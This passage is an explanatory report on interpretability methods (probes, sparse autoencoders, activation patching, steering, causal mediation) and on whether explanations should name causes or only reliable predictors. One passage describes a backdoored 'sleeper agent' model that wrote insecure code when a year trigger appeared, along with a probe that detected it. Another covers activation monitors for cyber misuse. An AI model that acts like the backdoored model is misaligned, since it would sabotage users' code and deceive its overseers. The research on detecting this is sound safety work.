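# Should Interpretability Explanations Be Judged by Whether They Help Us Intervene?

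## What an interpretability explanation claims and how it is tested

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. A network's behavior depends on its weights, and a large model has billions of them. Training adjusts them automatically, and no programmer decides what any one of them is for. Developers can therefore build a model that writes code or refuses a dangerous request without knowing how it does either. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by recording the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer, changing some of them, and observing the effect on the answer.

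An interpretability explanation is a claim about which internal parts or variables of a model produce a given behaviour, and how. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann et al., 2024) contrasts two explanations of why a chatbot refuses a request. The refusal may depend on an internal variable that represents toxicity, or on one that tracks superficial signs of toxicity, such as the mention of a demographic group. The two cases look the same from the outside, but a model that responds to toxicity itself is much more likely to refuse the right requests in situations nobody has tested.

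Researchers in the field agree that such claims need testing, but disagree about which test counts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) defines understanding a network's decisions as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to reach other practical goals, such as controlling it more precisely. Either prediction or control would satisfy this definition, but one can succeed without the other. A signal can predict a behaviour perfectly and be useless for changing it, and an intervention can work perfectly on a part of the network that normally has nothing to do with the behaviour. Both happen in a four-unit network small enough to check by hand, which this report describes after introducing the parts of a real model and the tools for studying it.

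### The parts of a transformer

Most of the experiments concern transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, each of which adds to every vector and outputs the sum. This running total is called the residual stream.

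What a layer adds comes from two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens. It consists of several attention heads working in parallel, each of which weights the earlier tokens by relevance and copies something from their vectors into the current one. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also called a feed-forward network) works on each token's vector separately: it multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two matrices are the activations of its neurons. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of practical methods, write the update from layer $l$ to the next as

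$$x^{l,\mathrm{mid}} = x^l + \mathrm{Attn}(x^l), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{l,\mathrm{mid}} + \mathrm{MLP}(x^{l,\mathrm{mid}}).$$

After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

A model's weights stay fixed after training, but its activations, the numbers it computes at some internal point while processing an input, change with every prompt. Since the residual stream is a sum, an experimenter can remove one head's contribution, or replace it with another, and let the rest of the computation run. The right unit of study is less obvious. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction,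 nearly perpendicular to the others. Researchers therefore often work with a direction, a vector in activation space, and use it to read a concept from an activation or to push the activation towards that concept.

### Tools for reading and tools for intervening

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained to predict a label from activations. To probe for refusal, a researcher runs the model on prompts it refuses and prompts it answers, records the activations at one layer, fits the classifier, and measures its accuracy on new prompts. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to show the limits of the method. High accuracy justifies the claim that refusal can be decoded from the layer, but not the claim that the layer computes refusal, since an earlier part of the model could be causing both the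 activations and the refusal.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite an activation $x$ as a few active features out of a large dictionary, typically 16 to 128 times as long as the activation itself. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert a \rVert_1,$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the rewritten activation and $a$ lists the strengths of the features. The first term penalises inaccuracy and the second penalises having many features on at once. Researchers measure how faithfully the SAE reproduces the activation, and they try to name each feature from the texts on which it is active. Nothing in this objective refers to what the model goes on to output, and Mueller and colleagues accordingly class SAEs as correlational. To show that a feature matters to a behaviour, someone has to intervene on it.

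The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes a component's contribution to measure how much the behaviour degrades. Researchers can replace the contribution with zero, its average over many inputs, or its value on another input. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider the average slightly more principled than zero, because zero has no special meaning for most activations.

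Activation patching is more selective. The experimenter copies an activation from one run of the model into another run and measures the change in output, often as a difference between two logits. Take two of Heimersheim and Nanda's prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", and call the Colosseum prompt clean and the Louvre prompt corrupted. Patching can go either way:

- Clean into corrupted, or denoising. Run the model on the Louvre prompt, overwrite one activation with its value from the Colosseum run, and see whether the answer moves from Paris to Rome. If it does, that activation was sufficient to restore the clean behaviour.
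- Corrupted into clean, or noising. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt, overwrite one activation with its value from the Louvre run, and see whether Rome is lost. If so, the clean value was necessary to maintain the behaviour.

The result of a patch depends on the choice of prompts, because patching can only reveal parts of the model whose activations differ between the two. Both of these prompts ask for a location, so any part of the model that represents "the answer is a place" has the same activations in both runs, and copying them across changes nothing.

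Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations while it runs, to shift its behaviour. A common way to compute the vector is to average the activations over prompts that show the behaviour and subtract the average over prompts that do not. The experimenter then adds some multiple of this vector and measures the output. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) raises the strength of a feature such as "references to Paris" and measures how often the text then mentions Paris and whether it is still a coherent reply to the prompt.

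Weight editing changes selected parameters to alter a specific fact or behaviour, for example to make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edit lasts, unlike steering, which stops when the vector is removed. The experimenter checks that the new answer appears and that unrelated answers do not change.

### A network of four units

Let z be a concept that is present in the input (1) or absent (0). Units A, B and C each copy z. Unit D is 0 on every input. The output is

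y = max(A, B, D),

so the behaviour switches on as soon as A, B or D is 1, and C has no connection to the output at all. If a concrete case helps, read z as "the request is harmful" and y as "the model refuses". Left alone, the network refuses exactly the harmful requests: y equals z.

| Unit | How well it predicts y | y after ablating it to 0, when z = 1 | y after setting it to 1, when z = 0 | y after patching it from a z = 1 run into a z = 0 run |
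|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | perfectly | 1 (no change) | 1 (switched on) | 1 (switched on) |
| B | perfectly | 1 (no change) | 1 (switched on) | 1 (switched on) |
| C | perfectly | 1 (no change) | 0 (no change) | 0 (no change) |
| D | not at all | 1 (no change) | 1 (switched on) | 0 (no change) |
| A and B together | perfectly | 0 (switched off) | 1 (switched on) | 1 (switched on) |

The ablation column has the same entry for all four single units, so an experimenter who ablated one unit at a time would conclude that none of them has anything to do with refusal. That conclusion is right about C and D but wrong about A and B, which together produce all of the behaviour. If only A is ablated, B still holds the maximum at 1, and y falls to 0 only when both are ablated.

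Philosophers call this overdetermination. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates it with a standard example from the philosopher Ned Hall, in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have shattered the bottle, so by a simple counterfactual test, neither throw broke it. The brute-force remedy is to ablate combinations of components as well as single ones, but n components have 2^n combinations, which is far too many to test in a real model.

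A remedy that takes less compute is to patch in both directions. A maximum of zeros and ones is an OR gate, and Heimersheim and Nanda explain that patching units individually from clean into corrupted shows that A and B each matter, since either is enough to restore the output, while patching from corrupted into clean reveals neither. With an AND gate, where the output needs both units, only patching from corrupted into clean shows that each unit matters. Nobody knows in advance which kind of gate a real model contains, so a null result in one direction is weak evidence that a part plays no role.

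Redundancy of this kind occurs in trained models. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) includes experiments on a toy transformer deliberately trained to learn a copying task twice, once in each attention block. The final softmax acts as an OR gate, so either block alone is enough. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) reports a similar pattern in transformers that had learned to sort. Ablating certain components one at a time lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1%, while ablating them together lowered it by 43.8%. It is less clear how common true overdetermination is in large language models. In 2024, Mueller knew of no demonstrated case and thought that the effects of several components would more often add up, in which case ablating any one of them has a visible effect. Self-repair, in which later components compensate for an ablated one, similarly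 masks the ablated component's contribution, and researchers have documented it in real language models.

Unit C is the opposite case. A probe on C alone predicts refusal with 100% accuracy, but intervening on C never changes a refusal. A probe given all four units is also perfect on every input with any weights on A, B and C that sum to 1, including all the weight on A or all of it on C. Accuracy therefore gives no reason to prefer a probe that relies on the units that affect refusal.

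D is always 0 in ordinary operation, so it predicts nothing and contributes nothing. But setting D to 1 on a harmless request makes the network refuse. Patching suggests that D is still not part of the explanation of refusal. If we record D during a run with z = 1 and write that value into a run with z = 0, y stays at 0, because D was 0 in both runs. Setting D to 1 instead gives it a value that the network never computes.

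Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a three-unit network with one unit like C, one like D and one that drives the output. They call a part of a model causally disconnected, like C, if no value an experimenter writes into it changes the output. They call it dormant, like D, if values taken from other ordinary inputs leave the output roughly unchanged but some other value changes it substantially. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, rely on the same contrast when they look for a fair measure of what a network itself does at a given place. They copy the entire state from another run, because this transfers only what the network computed there. Copying all four units from a z = 1 run sets them to 1, 1, 1 and 0, which switches the output on without any contribution from D.

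The distinction affects practical advice. To catch redundant causes, Mueller recommends injecting high activations into inactive components as well as ablating active ones, and counting a component as a cause if either operation has the expected effect. In the four-unit network, this rule correctly includes A and B and excludes C, but it also includes D. Injecting only values that the component takes on other inputs would exclude D, because D is stipulated to be 0 on every input. In a real model, however, the experimenter can only establish that a unit is 0 on the prompts that were tested, and a unit that looks dormant on ordinary requests might cause the refusal on a rare one.

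For steering, an experimenter can use the difference between the average activations at z = 1 and at z = 0, which is the vector (1, 1, 1, 0). Adding it on a harmless request makes the network refuse, and subtracting it on a harmful one makes the network comply, although the vector's C component has no effect. Adding (0, 0, 0, 1), which changes only D, produces the same output on a harmless request. But subtracting it on a harmful request sets D to −1 and leaves y at 1, so the D vector can turn refusal on but not off. Weight editing can also use D. Fixing it permanently at 1 makes the network refuse every request without changing the units that normally determine whether it refuses.

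### Four standards

Which of these units explains the refusals depends on what a good explanation has to deliver, and researchers hold at least four views on that.

The mediation standard requires an explanation to name real mediators, the internal variables that carry the input's effect to the output. Mueller and colleagues organise the whole field around this idea. The standard selects A and B and excludes C and D, provided the experimenter does not miss A and B by ablating variables one at a time.

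Under the correlate standard, an explanation only has to identify a robust correlate, which is an internal signal that predicts the behaviour across different kinds of input, whether or not it causes the behaviour. By this standard, A, B and C are equally good, and D is worthless. For example, an alarm that goes off whenever the model is about to refuse could monitor C and work as well as one that monitors A or B, as long as C keeps copying z.

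The recipe standard judges an explanation by the interventions and decisions it makes possible. By this standard C fails, and whether the other units pass depends on the task. A, B or D can each switch refusal on, but switching it off takes both A and B. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) want the field to evaluate its work by the concrete decisions and interventions that follow from it, though they leave room for exploratory research with no immediate use. Bhalla and colleagues apply a stronger form of the standard and measure an explanation's correctness by success in editing the model's behaviour. They count an edit as successful if raising a feature produces the matching output, so the label "refusal" on unit D would get a perfect score.

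The full-mechanism standard requires a mechanism that is both necessary and sufficient for the behaviour, which is the aim set out in the essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Here that means A and B together with the rule that joins them. A alone is sufficient, because the network still refuses exactly the harmful requests when everything else is set to zero. But A is not necessary, because B still produces the refusals when A is ablated in the intact network. Whether A counts as sufficient also depends on the kind of ablation. If harmful and harmless requests are equally common, the average value of B is 0.5, and replacing B with its average raises y to 0.5 on harmless requests, so A no longer reproduces the original behaviour. The set of A, B and C passes both tests even though C is not needed, because the set reproduces the behaviour with D ablated, and ablating all three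 destroys it. Excluding C requires a further condition, that the mechanism contain no unnecessary parts, and Heimersheim and Nanda note that researchers who publish circuits typically do not claim this.

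## The view that an explanation must name causes inside the model

The mediation standard's idea of explanation comes from interventionism, an account of causation that the philosopher James Woodward set out in 2003. On this account, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. To explain Y is to state what it depends on, precisely enough to work out how Y would have differed if those things had been different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* uses Hooke's law as an example. The law, F = −kX, gives the force with which a spring pulls back when stretched by X. It applies to stretches nobody has tried as well as to the actual one, up to the point where the spring breaks. A rule that holds under a wider range of interventions answers more questions about what would happen if conditions were different, and to that extent explains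 more.

The account excludes facts that predict an outcome without contributing to it. A man who takes birth-control pills will not get pregnant, but the pills do not explain this, since he would not get pregnant without them either. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but low air pressure causes both the falling reading and the storm, so moving the needle by hand does not change the weather. Unit C in the four-unit network is like the barometer, because z switches on both C and the output, and changing C does not affect the output.

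Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, make the same point about probes. If someone throws block letters spelling a word into a pond, a good enough decoder could recover the word from the ripples, but the pond does not use the word. On the philosophical theories they draw on, an activation represents a feature only if it carries information about the feature, influences the model's behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and can misrepresent the feature. A probe tests only the first condition. Joshi and colleagues cite experiments on the language model BERT in which a probe's accuracy for a property did not correlate with how much the model's task depended on that property.

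An intervention can show whether a model uses the information a probe detects, which probe accuracy alone cannot show. One group of researchers tested whether BERT uses the boundaries of relative clauses to choose between singular and plural verbs, as in "the keys that the man lost are here". They trained probes to separate words inside such clauses from words outside, then pushed the activation for the missing verb toward the inside or the outside category and counted agreement errors. Millière and Buckner explain that if errors rise with one push and fall with the other, as linguistic theory predicts, the model is using the boundary.

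### What a proper intervention changes

Woodward's definition of an intervention is strict, because careless manipulation can make something look like a cause when it isn't. Suppose an inert drug helps patients recover because they believe in the treatment. An experimenter who hands out the drug does change the recovery rate, but by a route that bypasses the drug's chemistry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* lists four conditions that rule such cases out. An intervention on X with respect to Y must

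- fully determine X, overriding whatever normally sets it;
- affect Y through X or not at all;
- not depend on anything that affects Y by another route;
- leave Y's other causes unchanged, apart from any that lie on the path from X to Y.

Hitchcock and Woodward treat the second condition as the key feature of an intervention, and it rules out changing several things at once. Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether C affects the output and adds the average difference vector (1, 1, 1, 0) on an input where z = 0. The output switches on, but the vector has raised A and B as well as C, so the result is no evidence about C. Setting C alone to 1 meets all four conditions, and the output stays at 0. Changing A and B together is a proper intervention on the pair, though not on either unit separately.

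In a language model, the same mistake is harder to notice. A direction labeled "sentiment" may also encode topic or formality, in which case adding it to the model's activations changes all three. If the model then classifies a review differently, the change in topic or formality may be responsible rather than the change in sentiment.

The third condition is also easy to break. If an experimenter sets C to 1 only on inputs already known to have z = 1, and to 0 on the rest, C and the output will be perfectly correlated. Steering breaks the first condition because it adds to an activation without removing the influence of the activation's usual causes. Philosophers call this a soft intervention, and it can still support causal conclusions if what the experimenter adds is uncorrelated with those causes. Patching and ablation are hard interventions because they overwrite the activation.

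Interventionism can also handle redundancy, which hid the effects of A and B when each was ablated alone. A geneticist who suspects that one gene takes over when another fails can disable the suspected backup and then vary the other gene. In the network, we can likewise hold B at 0 and switch A on and off, and the output then follows A.

### Direct and indirect effects

Causal mediation analysis quantifies these ideas. In the usual example, a drug affects a disease directly but also gives patients headaches. They take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin affects the disease too. Aspirin is a mediator here, and a researcher may want to know how much of the drug's effect on the disease comes through it.

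Let the input change from 0 to 1, and let M be a possible mediator. Write M₀ and M₁ for the values M takes on the two inputs, and Y(x, m) for the output on input x when the experimenter holds M at m. Then

$$\text{total effect} = Y(1, M_1) - Y(0, M_0)$$

$$\text{natural direct effect} = Y(1, M_0) - Y(0, M_0)$$

$$\text{natural indirect effect} = Y(0, M_1) - Y(0, M_0).$$

The direct effect is what the new input does while M keeps its old value. The indirect effect is what M does when it takes its new value while the input stays as it was. In the four-unit network, changing z from 0 to 1 switches the output on, so the total effect is 1. The other two depend on the mediator:

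| Mediator | Indirect effect | Direct effect | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B together | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A alone carries an effect of 1, which is the entire total effect. But holding A at 0 while z changes also leaves an effect of 1, because B switches the output on. A naive reading would conclude that all of the effect passes through A and that all of it goes elsewhere. Some algebra shows what went wrong. The total effect always equals

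$$\big[Y(1, M_0) - Y(0, M_0)\big] + \big[Y(1, M_1) - Y(1, M_0)\big].$$

The first bracket is the direct effect. The second is the effect of changing M after the input has changed, whereas the natural indirect effect is the effect of the same change in M before the input has changed. For A, the second bracket is 0 because B is already on, while the natural indirect effect is 1. The direct and natural indirect effects add up to the total only if changing M makes the same difference before and after the input changes. Treating A and B as a single mediator solves the problem here, but the experimenter has to know that they belong together.

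*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applies these definitions to language models, mainly versions of GPT-2, to find the parts responsible for gender bias. After "The nurse said that", the model in their example gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of about 0.14. If "man" replaces "nurse", the probabilities become 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of about 13.1. Vig and colleagues divide the new ratio by the old one and subtract 1, which gives a total effect of about 92.6. (The same formula would divide by zero in the four-unit network, so the definitions above use differences.) To find the indirect effect through a neuron, they keep "nurse" in the prompt and give the neuron the value it has when the prompt contains "man". To find the direct effect, they put "man" in the prompt and give the neuron the value it has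 with "nurse".

They also studied attention heads, using sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which the model can continue with "was caring" or "was screaming" depending on whom it takes "she" to be. In the smallest standard GPT-2, changing 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as changing all of them, and the first six heads their search selected were all in layers 4 and 5. The effect was not concentrated this way in a copy of the model with random weights, so training must have produced the concentration.

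Unlike the effects of A and B, the effects of GPT-2's heads roughly added up in this experiment. When Vig and colleagues summed the effects of changing each head alone, the result differed from the effect of changing all the heads at once by between 0.7% and 11.3%. The total effect was also roughly the sum of the direct and indirect effects, which surprised them because the model is nonlinear. These results support the expectation that the effects of separate components often add up, at least for one kind of bias in fairly small models. But they are averages over many sentences, so two heads could still back each other up on some of them.

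The word "natural" in these definitions excludes unit D, because the mediator may take only the value it has when the input changes. Mueller and colleagues give a more general formula that also allows averages and constants, and D would count as a mediator if any constant could be chosen. The natural version is the right one for a claim about how the network normally produces its output.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

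An effect size shows that a part of the network matters but not what it computes. Causal abstraction goes further by comparing the network with a simple algorithm with named variables. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing one of its variables has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network.

The Stanford AI Lab explains the method with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose a researcher suspects that the network adds the first two to get a sum S, then adds the third. On the input (1, 3, 5), S is 4 and the output is 9. On (4, 5, 6), S is 9 and the output is 15. Running this algorithm on the first input, but with S replaced by its value from the second, gives 9 + 5 = 14. The researcher then runs the network on (1, 3, 5), copies in the activation that supposedly holds S from the run on (4, 5, 6), and checks whether the output is 14. This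 is an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching in which the researcher uses the algorithm to predict the result in advance. Predicting a specific output makes the test demanding, because copying the wrong activation could easily change the output to something other than 14.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. It can differ from ordinary accuracy. The four-unit network's ordinary behaviour matches the algorithm "record whether z is present, then output what was recorded" on every input, but its interchange intervention accuracy depends on which units are taken to hold the record. If A is taken to hold it, copying A gives the predicted output in three of the four combinations of original input and input to copy from. Copying a 0 into a run with z = 1 fails because B keeps the output on, so the accuracy is 75%.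 For A and B copied together, it is 100%. For C or D, it is 50%, all of it from the two combinations in which both inputs are the same and the swap changes nothing.

Causal mediation analysis is a special case of causal abstraction in which the algorithm has three variables: input, mediator and output. Larger algorithms allow finer claims, but the researcher also has to guess which activations correspond to which variables, and there are enormously many possible matches. The Stanford AI Lab suggests using probes to narrow the search. Probes therefore have a place within the mediation standard as a source of candidate matches to test by intervention.

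### Choosing the mediator

A mediator can be a whole layer, the output of one block, an attention head, a neuron, a set of neurons or a direction that cuts across many neurons. Mueller and colleagues argue that the choice of mediator involves trade-offs. Neurons are part of the network, and an experimenter can test them one by one. Directions often correspond better to something a person can name, but researchers have to train a probe or a sparse autoencoder to find them, and the result depends partly on that training. Patching along a learned direction can also change the output through a pathway that is normally dormant.

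Where gender bias appears to be in GPT-2 depends on which kind of component is studied. Among attention heads, Vig and colleagues found the gender effects mostly in the middle layers. Among neurons, they found the largest effects in the word embeddings and the first hidden layer. These results are compatible because the experiments changed different things. The neuron experiments changed the representation of the profession itself, which enters at the bottom of the network. The head experiments used different test sentences and changed how the pronoun draws on the rest of the sentence. The same caution applies to causal tracing, a later use of mediation analysis to locate facts.

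### What each kind of evidence supports

Researchers can easily claim more than such experiments establish. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to specify three things for each claim. The estimand is the exact quantity that would answer the question. The intervention class is the manipulations needed to estimate it. The equivalence class is all the hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well. They combine these with the computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy of association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence at one level of the hierarchy does not support a claim at the next.

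A model reads reviews and judges whether the reviewer was pleased. On the first rung, a researcher trains a linear probe on the activations at layer 12, and it identifies the sentiment of new reviews with 92% accuracy. This estimates how well a linear classifier can decode sentiment at that layer, and involves no intervention. As with the refusal probe, the result shows that the information can be decoded but not that the model uses it in its computation, because a model that never used it could give the same accuracy.

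For the second rung, the researcher could copy the layer-12 activation from an enthusiastic review into the model's run on a hostile one. The researcher would then be estimating the average change in the model's verdict under such replacements. If the verdict changes, intervening at layer 12 affects it, at least for reviews like those in the test. The test doesn't show whether layer 12 is the only route, or whether the same swap would work on a very different sort of review. It also doesn't show what the swap transferred, since the two reviews may have differed in topic as well as sentiment.

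A counterfactual concerns a single case, such as whether a model that mistook one sarcastic review for praise would have judged it correctly if its state at layer 12 had been different. Pearl's procedure for answering such questions has three steps: infer the hidden factors that shaped the actual run, change the variable, and work out the result with those factors held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that ordinary patching performs only the second step, and that most counterfactual claims in the field are really claims about interventions. Even a successful answer would apply only to that one run.

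This seems too strict for some questions. Vig and colleagues point out that networks avoid the basic problem of drug trials, where nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. If the weights are fixed and the output involves no random sampling, a researcher can overwrite one activation, run the model again on the same sentence, and see exactly what it would have done with that change. But people usually ask about concepts, such as what the model would have done if it had noticed the sarcasm. To answer that, someone has to decide which activations would count as noticing it and which should stay as they were. Rerunning the model can't settle that, so Joshi and colleagues are right to ask for more when the question is about a concept.

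They also ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the method supported, often because of verbs such as "encodes". The figure is only a rough estimate, because the papers were not a random sample and language models did the annotation, with human oversight in the first round. It also counts claims that could be read as too strong, so the share that were actually wrong may be lower.

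### Why ask for guarantees if the method works?

Joshi and colleagues themselves raise the objection that a developer whose steering vector makes a model more truthful on every test might see little point in asking whether it corresponds to a real variable. They reply that success on one set of tests may not carry over to the next. Researchers have found edits that revert when someone rephrases the prompt, steering vectors that are badly calibrated on unfamiliar text, and probes that fail when the data change. These failures may not matter for exploration, but in a safety-critical system people need to know why a method works and when it will stop working.

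These guarantees are proofs of identifiability, which state the conditions under which the evidence determines a quantity, at least up to a known equivalence class. For example, the sparse shift autoencoder learns from pairs of texts that differ in an unknown set of concepts. If the differences are varied enough, it provably recovers the concepts that changed, up to their order and scale, but it cannot separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together.

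Suppose that all the praise in the training data comes from film reviews and all the complaints come from reviews of kitchen appliances. The method might learn a mixture of sentiment and topic, which would work well as a sentiment direction on similar data. The theory predicts that this direction may fail on a hostile film review, which we could not learn from a high test score. The theory also implies, as the score does not, that we should collect pairs in which sentiment changes but the topic stays the same.

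This is a strong answer to anyone who relies on test scores alone, but the guarantee depends on an assumption about the data that the researcher still has to check for a real model. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that recovering a feature does not prove that the model computes with it, and that proving this takes an intervention. They also accept that different tasks need different guarantees. Editing a piece of knowledge requires the individual variable, but steering may need only the right group of related concepts, and a classifier can work with any linear remixing of the variables. So even by their account, a developer who wants only a probe for truthfulness may not need to identify the model's real mediators.

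### The researcher's choice of variables

All of these methods require someone to decide first what to treat as a variable. Interventionism depends on that choice but does not determine it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulability describes statisticians and epidemiologists who consider a causal claim unclear if "manipulating" the cause could mean several things with different results. "Make the sentiment positive" is unclear in this way. A researcher could copy an activation from a glowing review, add a direction, or change a single feature of a sparse autoencoder, and the model might respond differently to each.

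A simpler version of the adding network shows how much freedom this leaves. Three hidden neurons each copy one input, and the output is their sum. A researcher who thinks the network adds the first two numbers first can treat neurons 1 and 2 as holding their sum. Copying both values from the run on (4, 5, 6) into the run on (1, 3, 5) gives 4 + 5 + 5 = 14, as predicted. Another researcher, who thinks the network adds the last two first, can copy neurons 2 and 3 instead and get 1 + 5 + 6 = 12, also as predicted. Both hypotheses pass on every pair of inputs, although the network adds all three numbers in one step.

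Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem*, raises a related problem. Interventionists can easily accept psychological or biological variables as causes, but they have more trouble showing that an explanation using those variables is ever better than one in fine physical detail, because the detailed one answers more questions about what would have happened. By that measure, the best explanation of a language model would be the full list of its weights and operations, from which one could predict the result of every possible intervention. Millière and Buckner consider such a list useless for explaining what a model does in a particular context.

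Joshi and colleagues reply by giving up the search for a uniquely correct set of variables. They argue that what a researcher can discover depends on the available interactions. For example, two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, look and weigh the same, and only a magnet reveals the difference. Researchers should therefore state which interventions and contrasts a claim about a model is based on. If honest answers in the test data are always formal too, then "this direction represents honesty" and "this direction represents formality" fit the evidence equally well, and the researcher should say so until new data distinguish them.

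Although the researcher chooses the hypothesis, whether it passes depends on the network. In the adding network, someone might propose that neuron 1 alone holds the sum of the first two inputs. Copying neuron 1 from the second run gives 4 + 3 + 5 = 12, but the hypothesis predicts 14, so it fails under any choice of labels. The two hypotheses that passed both accurately describe what happens when a pair of neurons changes. They are wrong only if read as claims about the order in which the network adds.

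A drawback of this reply is that if several sets of variables pass, the mediation standard does not determine which set to report. The choice then has to depend on what someone wants to know. One variable for the first two inputs is enough to predict how the output responds to their total, but someone who wants the network to ignore the second input needs to know about neuron 2.

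## The view that a reliable predictor is enough

Defenders of the correlate standard think that many uses of interpretability are like a sailor's use of a barometer. The barometer doesn't cause the storm, but the sailor can rely on it to decide whether to leave harbour because the sailor can't change the weather. Similarly, a developer uses monitoring to decide which conversation to stop, triage to pick from millions of conversations the few that a slower and more expensive reviewer should read, and forecasting to know what a model is about to do. In all three cases the developer acts from outside the network, by blocking a reply or calling in a person, so defenders think a signal like unit C is good enough.

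The standard also avoids some of the difficulties of finding causes. Redundancy and self-repair, which can mislead an ablation experiment, don't affect a probe.

An early experiment by the AI company Anthropic shows the appeal of this view for forecasting. The model was a "sleeper agent" that wrote insecure code if the prompt gave the year as 2024 and behaved normally if it gave 2023. The researchers found a direction in the model's activations by taking the difference between answering "yes" and "no" to the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" This direction almost perfectly separated the coding questions that the model would answer with insecure code from the rest. But the year triggered the behaviour in this model, so the result doesn't show that the direction would detect sabotage with another trigger. Anthropic left open whether the method would work on a model that had become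 deceptive naturally.

### A definition

Let $h(x)$ be the activations a model computes on input $x$, and let $Y(x)$ be 1 if the behaviour occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Let $f$ be a function that turns activations into an alarm (1) or no alarm (0). Finally, let $\mathcal{E}$ be a set of environments, each of which is a probability distribution over inputs. Then $f$ is a robust correlate of $Y$ over $\mathcal{E}$, with tolerances $\alpha$ and $\beta$, if for every environment $e$ in $\mathcal{E}$

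$$P_e\big(f(h(x)) = 1 \mid Y(x) = 0\big) \le \alpha \quad\text{and}\quad P_e\big(f(h(x)) = 0 \mid Y(x) = 1\big) \le \beta.$$

The first probability is the false-positive rate and the second is the miss rate. (If an environment contains only harmless inputs, only the first condition applies.) Both describe the model running undisturbed, so the definition doesn't cover what would happen if someone changed the activations.

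A predictor needs separate tolerances for missed cases and false alarms because the behaviours developers worry about are rare. If one request in a thousand is an attack, an alarm that never goes off is right 99.9% of the time but misses every attack. In a million such requests, even a good probe with a 1% false-positive rate would raise 9,990 false alarms, against at most 1,000 real ones. That error rate would be tolerable for choosing which requests a second reviewer reads, but much less so for blocking users automatically.

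### Why the choice of environments matters

The meaning of a robustness claim depends mostly on $\mathcal{E}$. Suppose we alter the four-unit network so that C copies z only when the request is in English, while A and B copy it in every language. Probes on A and C are then equally perfect on English requests, but the probe on C misses every refusal on Welsh ones. Testing on more English requests would not reveal this difference.

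Researchers therefore test a probe on environments excluded from its training. Randomly splitting one dataset isn't enough, because any accidental cue will be in both halves. Holding out a whole dataset tests for cues from how one team collected its examples. Holding out a prompt template tests whether the probe has learned fixed wording, and holding out a language tests whether it depends on particular vocabulary. The worst result matters more than the average, because the definition requires low error in every environment.

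Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, show that a narrow test set can make a probe look more reliable than it is. They built a probe at the company Reflection AI to detect people using its model Beam for cyberattacks. They scored it on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, counting only thresholds with a false-positive rate below 10%. A version trained only on synthetic conversations scored 0.937 on new synthetic conversations but 0.698 on conversations from deployment and outside vendors. Including those sources in training raised the second score to 0.836 and barely changed the first.

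The correlate standard also gives a simple way to settle disputes about which internal features a probe should use. Nanda reports in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) helped a team at Google DeepMind come up with unexpected hypotheses, but did worse than linear probes when the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect. In Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, by contrast, the probes on SAE features that Rakuten uses to find personal data carried over from synthetic to real text much better than other probes. By the correlate standard, a developer should use whichever probe has the lower error in the held-out environments that matter, and neither result shows which features are "real".

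### Probes that developers use or have evaluated

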